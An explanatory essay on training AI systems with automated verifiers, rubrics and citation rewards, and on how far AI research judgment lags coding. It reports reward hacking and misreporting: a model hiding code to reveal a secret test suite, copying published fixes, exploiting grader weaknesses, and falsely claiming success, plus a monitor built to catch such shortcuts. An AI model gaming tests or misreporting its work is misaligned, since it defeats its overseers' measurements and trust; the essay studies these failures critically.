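Companies build training tasks from the same kind of material, so these flaws also affect what models learn. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes splitting a merged pull request into the repair and its tests, and keeping the tests if they fail before the repair and pass after it. This shows that the tests detect that repair, but they may still require things that the task description doesn't mention. The team therefore had an AI agent look for unclear instructions and mismatched tests. Bad tasks were much more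 common among those the team's model never solved, so some of the problems that looked hardest were defective. Removing the bad tasks improved training results on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

### How models learn to beat the test

Random errors by a verifier mostly slow learning down. Errors that a model can find and repeat are worse, because training reinforces the behavior that exploits them. Suppose two of the eight attempts at the restart bug pass. In one, the model repairs the code, and in the other, it copies the maintainers' fix from a later version online. Both earn the same reward, so the update encourages copying as strongly as repairing. Copying also works on many other tasks.

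Controlled experiments have reproduced the result. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a language model against an imperfect verifier that stayed unchanged throughout. The model's reward rose while its correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of its answers reversed the trend. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights against deliberately weakened verifiers, while an exact verifier scored every attempt in the background. With one of the weakened verifiers, true performance fell in every replication, though not always by a statistically significant amount.

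The same behavior can spoil a measurement of coding skill. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

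METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how it counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

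None of the three scoring rules gives a trustworthy estimate. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's skill, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is more than twenty times as large. METR did not call any of the estimates robust, and concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A government that had set a threshold of 50 hours would have had to choose a scoring rule before it knew whether the model had crossed it.

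### Why a fixed verifier may stop working

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no single repair to the tests will solve this problem for good. People can't fully specify what they want from a program, and often notice a requirement only when they see software that violates it. Every verifier therefore only approximates what the user wants. Training rewards whatever passes the verifier, and a stronger model finds more ways to pass without meeting the user's needs. Even without cheating, a verifier can become useless once the model passes every time.

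The Qwen team rates verifiers by whether they are cheap enough for large-scale training, how much of the user's intent they capture, and how well they withstand a model that is training against them. The common types each fall short on one of these:

| Verifier | Cheap at scale | Captures intent | Resists exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Yes | Only a thin layer | Relatively well |
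| A language model acting as judge | Yes | Yes | Poorly |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The team's main experiment trained a model called Qwen-Turbo on bug-fixing tasks. The engineers had removed later changes from each project's history and cut off the internet where a task didn't need it. These precautions stopped some tricks from raising the pass rate. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation software passed only 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. But the roughly 4% of attempts that retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time, so training would tend to make this behavior more common.

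The team then added a monitor that examines each attempt's commands, network use and edits, and reduces the reward when they match a known shortcut. At intervals during training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of recent attempts to look for new tricks, and recurring ones go onto the monitor's list. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the results were:

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
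|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes (sum of the rows above) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor scored almost eight points higher on the tests, but the monitored model solved one and a half times as many problems without a detected shortcut.

The same monitor decided what counted as a shortcut in the evaluation, so any trick it failed to recognize appears in the top row, and the remaining rate of cheating could be well above 0.56%. The experiment compared training with and without a monitor, so it doesn't show how long an unchanging monitor would have worked. It does show that a fixed set of tests failed in this training run and that watching how the model worked helped a great deal. The broader claim, that every fixed reward eventually fails as models improve, rests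 mainly on the argument about unstated intent.

### Does the full automation of coding have to wait for judgment?

An AI counts as an automated coder only if it can replace a company's software engineers, including in the work that tests can't check. If models learn to code mainly from tests, they may not be able to do that work until they acquire judgment in some other way.

This argument applies especially to research code. A program that compares two learning-rate schedules could tune the peak rate carefully for one and leave the other at a poor default. Every test would pass and the runs would finish, but the researchers would draw the wrong conclusion. To catch the mistake, a reviewer has to understand what makes the comparison fair, which is part of designing the experiment.

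However, many of the faults that maintainers complain about look fixable. METR expects that better prompts could remove many of them. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that wrote the original change also supplied 69.6% of the later fixes. Engineers can also close known loopholes. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) rebuilds each program from its source, runs it from an account that can't read the expected answers, and stops the agent's processes before calculating the reward. Its developers also attacked their own verifiers with fake solutions.

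AI review could cover more of what tests miss, and the Qwen team has some encouraging results. When a model graded web pages from their source code and screenshots, the model in training learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. A judge given recordings of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in, avoided this problem. The team also trained a model on its own engineers' reactions to a coding assistant. Complaints were nearly six times as common as praise, and about a fifth of them concerned misunderstood requests. Training on these reactions, without using tests as the signal, produced a score of 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

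But AI reviewers have weaknesses too. For large programs written from scratch, Qwen's reviewers at first often read the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, or excused failures. With better instructions, the best reviewer picked the program with the best test results, out of up to four, 70.4% of the time. That figure doesn't show that the reviewer detected anything that tests miss. A model can also learn during training to exploit a model-based judge. In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that after about 450 rounds of training, a model was giving a single bracket or a long run of meaningless text as its answer, and one small judge was marking it correct.

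METR thinks it possible but fairly unlikely that some of the maintainers' standards will also matter less once AI does most of the maintenance. It reasons that AI can read messy code quickly, but that clear structure and good documentation become more useful as a project grows.

Better verifiers will probably be able to check most of the requirements that maintainers can write down, including test coverage, documentation, style and common security flaws. They will help less with deciding what the software should do, because the verifier would need the same judgment that the model is supposed to learn. Those decisions may take up few engineering hours, and a company could leave them to a handful of people while automating nearly everything else. But an AI that could replace those people too might already have much of the judgment that research requires. The strict automated coder milestone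 could therefore come later than we would expect from test scores, and closer in time to the automation of research.

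## Can research judgment be trained when there is no test to pass?

A test suite that runs in one minute can check code 1,440 times a day on one machine. If the only way to find out whether a research idea works is a three-day training run on 64 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), one result takes 4,608 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning needs many results, so anyone who wants to use it to train research judgment has to replace the real outcome with a signal that takes less time and computing to get. Researchers have recently tried citations, small experiments and written grading criteria.

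### Why judgment is hard to reward

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 512 attempts per step. If scoring each attempt required a three-day experiment, a single step would use about 2.4 million GPU-hours. Even a company with enough chips to run all 512 experiments at once would wait three days for each step, so the full training run would take 85 years.

Smaller experiments are faster, but their results may not hold at larger scale. The learning-rate schedule in the earlier example helped at two small model sizes and had no effect at the largest. Rewarding an AI based only on the small runs would have taught it to recommend the schedule.

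Human experts are slow too. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, needed 225 hours of expert time to compare 100 pairs of research plans. One step of R1-Zero's training used five times as many verdicts.

The verdicts are also noisy, because repeated runs of the same experiment start from different random numbers and give slightly different results. Suppose the new schedule is better by half the standard deviation of those repeats. If the variation follows a bell curve, the better schedule will still score worse 36% of the time when the team runs each schedule once. To cut that to 5%, the team would have to average 22 runs of each, which would take about 203,000 GPU-hours in total.

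Even a perfectly measured result can mislead, because a good decision can have a bad result. A project with a 10% chance of a gain worth 30 times its cost is an excellent bet because it returns three times its cost on average, but it fails nine times out of ten. Training on outcomes would favor such bets only after the model had seen many of them, and a research team makes few decisions of that size in a year.

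### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows him in defining the two ends. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, meaning that people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good.

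Some fuzzy tasks are easy to train on. People can't write down a rule for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but they agree on which photographs contain one, so their labels make a good reward. Training is harder on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In 1880, for example, most physicists believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether, so a model rewarded for agreeing with leading physicists would have learned to give the same wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research, which includes deciding which directions deserve resources, among these tasks.

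When a task has no test to pass, training on human approval can make errors harder to find. Reviewers penalize the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that remain after training tend to be the ones they miss.

Bowkis and colleagues write about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They think research that makes AI more capable is less fuzzy, because benchmarks measure its results fairly directly. This weakens the case that judgment must lag behind coding, since AI speeding up its own development depends mainly on capability research. However, each benchmark score still requires a training run.

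In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reported that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although much of its 2025 research on supervising difficult work had focused on them. He didn't know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so methods that rely on reasoning didn't help.

A reader replied that work that looks crisp also requires fuzzy judgment, as the coding step of the learning-rate project does. If so, a company can't simply automate the crisp tasks and have people check the fuzzy ones.

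### Predicting which papers get cited

A paper's influence takes years to show, but citations already show how influential many older papers have been. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this citation record into a reward. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had received significantly more citations.

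They trained a model called Scientific Judge to read the two titles and abstracts, reason about them, and pick the paper with more citations. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so they could use GRPO just as they would for code. In testing, the model saw each pair twice, in both orders, and had to be right both times. Independent guesses would score 25%. The version built on Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, improved on every test:

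| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training data ended | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Which of two conference submissions reviewers scored higher | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Physics papers, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first of these tests. Tong and colleagues also compared papers linked to the same faculty member, and papers on closely matched topics. Training still raised scores by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so the judge had learned to do more than recognize famous laboratories or fashionable subjects.

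Even so, ranking finished papers is easier than choosing what to work on. An abstract usually reports what a study found, which a researcher choosing a project doesn't know yet. The training pairs also leave out projects that failed and never became papers. Citations measure attention, and a convenient method can get more of it than a correct one. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first.

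They then used a 4-billion-weight version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. Given one of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025, it suggested several follow-up studies. The judge compared each suggestion with every other, and a suggestion's reward was the share of comparisons it won, so no idea needed an absolute score. Three other language models then voted on which ideas had more potential, and preferred the larger trained Thinker's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

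Much of this gain did not depend on citation data. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not learned from that data, the Thinker still won 73.0% of the time. About three-quarters of the improvement over an even split therefore came from training the Thinker to satisfy an ordinary language model's preferences. Citation training mattered somewhat more for ideas based on papers from later in 2025, for which the Thinker won 83.0% of the time with it and 70.5% without it.

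Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The votes show that language models found them promising, which is weak evidence that they would work.

### Running every idea

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Earlier studies had found that language models' ideas often look convincing but prove ineffective when human researchers carry them out, so the team built a system that runs every idea. One model proposes a change to a training program, a second writes the code, and a cluster of GPUs runs it. The measured result is the reward, and an idea that fails to run earns zero.

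Si and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B on two problems, with no training data beyond the problems and their starting programs. In the first, the model had to improve a 25-minute training run of a small language model on eight GPUs, and the reward rose as the small model's prediction errors fell. In the second, it had to improve on GRPO for teaching mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the reward was that model's accuracy on validation problems. Each round of training used 128 ideas for the first problem and 256 for the second.

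Each evaluation on the first problem took about 3.3 GPU-hours, roughly 1/1,400 of the compute used by a three-day run on 64 GPUs. At that rate, training a model on a single research problem for 68 rounds still takes up to 29,000 GPU-hours.

The average idea improved. On the mathematics problem, mean accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, with failed ideas counted as zero. But the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement on either problem, and the ideas became more alike. On the language-model problem, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round used one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard component for another or averaging several saved copies of the model. The count had risen to 119 of 128 by round 68.

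Suppose a safe change always scores 0.5, while an ambitious one scores 0.7 one time in twenty and otherwise crashes and scores 0. The ambitious change averages 0.035, so GRPO pushes the model towards the safe one. A research laboratory would prefer the ambitious change because it needs only one good result. If it tried 128 ambitious ideas, it would have a 99.9% chance of at least one 0.7, while 128 safe ones would never score above 0.5.

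The model also began to reason less before proposing an idea, whereas R1-Zero had reasoned more during training. Ideas that followed long reasoning were less likely to run successfully, probably because they were more complicated. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similar ideas, but stopped early when they saw no clear gains. An evolutionary search, which feeds earlier results back to a model without changing its weights, did find much better ideas on both problems.

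This loss of variety resembles the earlier finding that RLVR can raise pass@1 without raising pass@k. It matters more for research, where a rare good idea can be worth more than a hundred adequate ones. The cause may be standard GRPO rather than execution rewards in general. For example, a reward based on the best idea in each group would weaken the incentive to produce only safe ideas.

Running the experiment doesn't remove reward hacking either. Several times during development, models changed the small language model in a way that let it see the words it was supposed to predict, and Si and colleagues had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent this. They also didn't test whether the winning ideas work on larger models. People had chosen both problems and both measures of success, so the experiment trained a model to form hypotheses but not to choose problems.

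### Grading plans against a rubric

A rubric replaces one vague verdict with several narrower ones. A grader, usually a language model, checks the work against a list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted total. In its simplest form this is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)$$

where *x* is the task, *y* is the answer, *cⱼ* records how well the answer meets criterion *j*, and *wⱼ* is that criterion's weight. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, RLVR is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. Developers can therefore use both in the same training run. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers, combined with rubrics for open-ended questions, did better than either alone.

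Goel and colleagues, many of them at Meta, used rubrics to train models to plan research. They had a language model read 6,872 accepted machine-learning papers and extract a research goal and a ten-item rubric from each. One goal is to build a system that automatically improves the instructions language models receive for using software tools. Its rubric requires the system to work without manual help, which the goal mentions, and to have a rule for when to stop revising, which the goal doesn't mention but a careful researcher would think of.

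The researchers trained Qwen3-30B to write plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. Only the grader could see the rubric, which made judging a plan easier than writing one. A rubric item counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan was also free of general faults such as vagueness or wasted effort. Plans had to stay under 750 words, because longer plans meet more criteria by chance and language models tend to score them higher.

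Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal:

| What the experts compared | Share preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to a graduate student | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness of the experiments | 72.5% |
| Likely research results | 73.4% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
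| Feasibility, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

These are the best results so far for training experimental design, and they come from human experts instead of another model. The overall improvement was modest, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The bottom two rows show that the trained model proposed experiments that were more thorough but harder to carry out. In a laboratory short of GPUs, an overcomplicated plan can be a serious failure of judgment.

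The model also began to exploit its grader. After about 120 steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped rising with them. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have raised the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. A company training the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to check against, and the researchers say it would need human experts to judge when to stop.

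They did not carry out the plans and deliberately left judgments of novelty and scientific value to people. They also suggest that the training may have drawn out planning skill the model already had, which is similar to the reliability account of RLVR.

An alternative is to train a model to imitate good examples. Leike suggests that companies could collect examples of research taste if taste became a bottleneck. Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model to imitate reference plans drawn from the papers. The share of rubric items it satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning with the model grading itself raised the share to 21.7%. The reference plans were often vague summaries, though, so this result doesn't rule out that imitating better examples would work.

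A rubric is only as good as its criteria, and plausible criteria often turn out to be bad. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested criteria for judging web page design. They used a criterion in the reward only if it agreed with expert designers on at least 85% of pairs, gave a page a lower score when it was damaged and a higher one after it was repaired, resisted pages built to fool it, and gave stable scores. Only 7 of 16 automatic measurements and 6 of 10 rubric dimensions passed all four tests. A small model trained with the surviving criteria in its reward beat its untrained version in 60% of blind expert comparisons.

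Researchers could check parts of a research rubric in the same way. They could add a flaw to a sound experiment plan, such as tuning the peak learning rate for only one of the two schedules being compared, and see whether the grader detects the flaw. A similar test would be hard to devise for whether learning-rate schedules were worth studying. The value of a research direction may also take years to appear, whereas a designer can see at a glance whether a page looks good.

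### Learning judgment by replicating papers

A published paper gives a trainer the result of an experiment but leaves out many of the decisions behind it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used such papers to train a model called Faraday. They took 100 well-known papers on machine learning and on AI for science, removed one results figure at a time, and asked an agent to reproduce the missing figure within an hour on a seventh of a GPU. They named the resulting set of 310 tasks Replica. Many of the original experiments are too large for these limits, so the agent has to shrink them while still testing what they were meant to test.

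Faraday has 27 billion weights and gives coding work to OpenAI's much larger Codex agent. It mainly decides what to ask Codex for and whether to trust the results. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric covering five things: how closely the new figure matches the old one, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment really tests that claim, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether it behaved honestly. A judge built on GPT-5.5 had ten minutes to read the work and could rerun the code. Falck and colleagues averaged three judgments per attempt. They also had the judge mark which parts of an attempt deserved credit.

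Faraday was trained on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers, and it scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of them. On 68 new tasks from AI-for-science papers, it beat both models on 60%, and its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. One task was to train a small network to produce a rhythm. When the first attempt failed, Codex began to set the network's weights by hand, although the point of the experiment was to train it. Faraday stopped Codex and found a way to train the network.

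Of all the projects, this one perhaps comes closest to training models to read results and decide what to do next. But the evidence depends heavily on the judge, which supplied both the reward and the main test scores. To check the judge, Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank attempts and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Agreement was 0.19 between the judge and the experts, and 0.30 among the experts themselves. Ignoring ties, the judge ordered about 60% of pairs as an expert did, and two experts agreed on about 65%. The team had picked the tasks on which the rubric judge and a simpler judge disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.

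The low agreement between experts is a problem for any reward of this kind. A model can match experts only as closely as they match each other, unless many opinions are averaged. That would be expensive, since Falck and colleagues paid £150 per ranking before bonuses. Experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 further cases, but the team had chosen cases in which the judge had already rated Faraday far ahead. The result therefore doesn't show whether experts would prefer Faraday on a typical task.

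### Could judgment come from training on checkable tasks?

If a model can pick up judgment as a by-product of long programming projects, as suggested earlier, judgment may not need its own reward. This possibility is the most direct challenge to the claim that judgment must lag behind coding.

Some learned skills clearly transfer. R1-Zero began rechecking its work without any reward for doing so. Goel and colleagues trained one version of their planner only on medical goals, and AI graders scored it 15% higher than the untrained model on machine-learning goals. Tong and colleagues' judge improved at physics after training on computer science, and training Faraday on machine-learning papers helped it with papers from other sciences.

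Except for R1-Zero, though, these models show only that a model trained to judge research in one field can judge it in another when the kind of reward stays the same. The argument depends on a stronger claim, that skill learned on tasks with tests carries over to tasks without them.

Faraday's results give a reason to doubt that coding practice fully teaches the skills replication requires. GPT-5.5 is an excellent coder, yet it did better at replication when a much smaller model directed it. Before its replication training, that smaller model had scored below every other agent in the comparison, using the same coding tool. Falck and colleagues also automatically rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds, but this barely narrowed the gap. If coding practice had already taught GPT-5.5 most of what replication requires, the smaller model's training should have added less. However, the comparison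 relies on the same imperfect judge.

Other evidence that skills don't fully carry over is informal. A LessWrong post, *benchmarking real work*, gives the impression that models do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. It suggests that tasks whose scores can improve step by step make good training environments, so benchmarks full of them overstate what models can do. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

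Bad habits could carry over from coding to research as well as good ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. A researcher who responds to an inconvenient result by cheating or falsely claiming success has poor judgment, even if they write good code.

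A better experiment would be to train one model further using only tasks with tests, then have experts compare its research decisions before and after. Even then, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, people can't directly measure performance on the tasks they are worst at judging. The evidence so far suggests that some skill probably carries over from tasks with tests to research judgment, but we don't know how much. It doesn't support confident claims that judgment needs checkable rewards or that enough coding practice will produce it.

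### Do uncheckable tasks become checkable?

A task can look impossible to grade because the models attempting it are bad at it. One researcher asked 12 models, spanning about three years of progress, to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two programs argue about which digit an image shows, revealing a few pixels at a time to a judge. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher checked each attempt against 14 requirements.

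When attempts were judged only on whether the whole experiment worked, almost all failed until GPT-5, and then most succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some of the later failures came from small errors in mostly correct programs by GPT-4.1 and o3, such as a missing minus sign that made the two debaters cooperate instead of compete.

Even with a detailed rubric, early attempts would have received nearly identical low scores, so GRPO would have had little to learn from comparing them. Once attempts became partly right, the same rubric could separate the better from the worse. The obstacle in 2023 was the quality of the attempts, though an observer then might have concluded that the task was unsuitable for reinforcement learning.

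This is a good warning against assuming that tasks we can't check today will never be checkable. But it is a single task with three attempts per model, and the newer models' training data may have included descriptions of the experiment. More importantly, the 14 requirements could be written from a known correct version of the experiment. Nobody has such a list for choosing next year's research direction. The example is therefore better evidence about carrying out and checking experiments than about choosing them.

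Better coding models could also improve the reward used to train research judgment. Si and colleagues' system gave zero to any idea that its coding model failed to implement, so a good idea could score zero because of bad code. On the mathematics problem, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when the same model wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 did. With GPT-5 writing the code, half the ideas that could have run would have scored zero. As coding improves, this will happen to fewer good ideas, and the reward will depend more on the idea itself. Automating coding could therefore bring automated judgment sooner.

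Models also become better graders as they improve, but the work they have to grade becomes harder too. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable agents to design more elaborate experiments that reviewers will find harder to evaluate. Goel and colleagues' planner learned to exploit a grader that had started out equally capable. Whether grading keeps up probably depends on the task. Spotting an unfair comparison is much easier than designing a good experiment, but recognizing a promising research direction may be almost as hard as thinking of one.

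Leike suggests compensating for weak taste by letting models try many ideas, including ones a better judge would reject, then keeping the interesting results and repeating them to check that they hold. This works best where experiments take little compute and time. Even if coding took no time, trying sixteen ideas at the scale of the three-day run would occupy 1,024 GPUs for three days, and a company with fewer GPUs would have to choose among the ideas first.

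## How far behind coding is AI research judgment in late 2026?

Evaluators can measure coding skill in hours of human work, or by how much faster a program runs. To measure research judgment, they usually have to ask experts to judge a few pieces of AI research. The results don't share a scale, so the most informative studies are the very few in which the same AI had to write the code and make the research decisions in one project.

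### Coding on tasks that a program can score

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. This works only if some of the tasks are too hard for the model. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could then tell whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical accident.

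METR published a major update on 20 November 2026. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year.

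The true length of the horizons is less certain. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR took its human times from a small, unrepresentative group of its peers. If those people were all twice as fast as typical programmers, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, although the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin also quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real work. Automatic scoring made the tasks less open-ended and reduced the need for value judgments, and few tasks required the model to use a limited resource efficiently. The time horizon therefore measures performance on coding tasks that require much less judgment than real work.

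In a more specialized test by Anthropic, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Anthropic's models achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Because speedups multiply, the later model wasn't necessarily 17 times as skilled. If one change makes the program 2.7 times as fast, four such changes make it about 53 times as fast.

The starting program also matters a lot. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's test of six AI models on this task, which started from a record set in March 2026 and allowed up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster.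 Apparent gains by two older models turned out to be noise.

METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human effort would buy about 4%. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI models' ideas were usable in principle, but many were unoriginal.

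A clock is an almost perfect verifier, but the AI models made little progress once the obvious improvements were gone. Faster checking didn't give them new ideas, though a large enough search may compensate. The company Prime Intellect reported in 2026 that its agents beat a human baseline on the same contest by testing training setups on a large scale.

### Two tests of judgment at METR

METR's November update also includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Someone designing an evaluation has to decide which ability is worth measuring, find tasks that reveal it, and anticipate how a model might get a high score without having that ability. These decisions resemble the first three steps of the learning-rate project.

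Newsroom America reports that METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design could pass the bar without being useful, for example by being coherent and workable but not measuring anything METR needed to know. Newsroom America doesn't explain what the bar was, so "above the bar" doesn't prove that a model designed an evaluation METR would use.

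On either reading, the models improved over the year but still fell short of what an evaluation organization wants from its staff. The graders worked for METR and judged designs in their own specialty, so they may have been stricter than other researchers. They were also in a good position to notice when a design looked sensible but they would learn nothing from it.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task is probably based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) used to test Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Researchers need to judge arguments when no experiment can settle a question, such as whether a set of results supports the conclusion drawn from it. The press account gives no comparison with models from a year earlier, so we can't tell how fast models are improving at this skill.

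The human comparison is also harder to interpret than in coding. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so a model's score has to depend on how closely its judgments match those of human raters. A judgment that differs from theirs could be wrong, or it could reflect something the raters missed. For current models, error seems more likely, but the distinction will matter more as they improve.

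### Giving an agent an unpublished research question

The most direct comparison of coding and judgment comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They obtained two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave an AI agent each paper's main research question and asked the paper's original authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation.

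The design avoids two problems with other tests. The agent couldn't find the answer online or remember it from training, because it was unpublished. The graders had also spent months on the same question, so they could spot faults that an ordinary reviewer might miss. Peer review is very noisy. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

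The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which had performed best in trial runs. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional GPU credits, its own computer and full web access. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper good enough for a top AI conference.

Both agents wrote and ran all the code without human help, but the authors rejected both papers. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, and rated their confidence in these verdicts at 4 and 5 out of 5. They criticized the choice of data and experiments, found the writing dense, and said the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

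The steps of the learning-rate project show where the agents went wrong:

| Step | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Not tested, because the authors supplied the question |
| Form a hypothesis | Proposed directions very similar to the authors' own |
| Design the experiment | Tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up |
| Write the code and run it | Completed the engineering without help |
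| Read the result | Presented negative results from tests that were too small as real findings |
| Decide what next | Dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards |

In the second row, the agents started with sensible ideas but abandoned them on weak evidence. In the learning-rate project, an agent making this mistake might run each schedule once on a tiny model, find no difference and report that schedules don't matter.

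The agents also managed their resources badly. Both finished with hours remaining and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could see their spending and Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use what was left. A human researcher might also fail to produce a good paper in six days, but these agents stopped early with papers that didn't meet their own standard. METR had acknowledged that its original coding tasks rarely test how well agents manage resources.

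Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to have other AI systems review their drafts. In dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the researchers later raised. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. So current models can recognize some bad research even when an agent built on them can't use the criticism to improve its work. This could make the weakness easier to train away, since a reviewer that reliably finds real faults can also supply a reward.

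Two papers are a tiny sample. Even if agents succeeded at 78% of such projects, they would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The low scores and the similar mistakes in both runs make a success rate that high implausible, but they aren't enough to determine whether agents would succeed at one project in ten or one in a hundred. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question.

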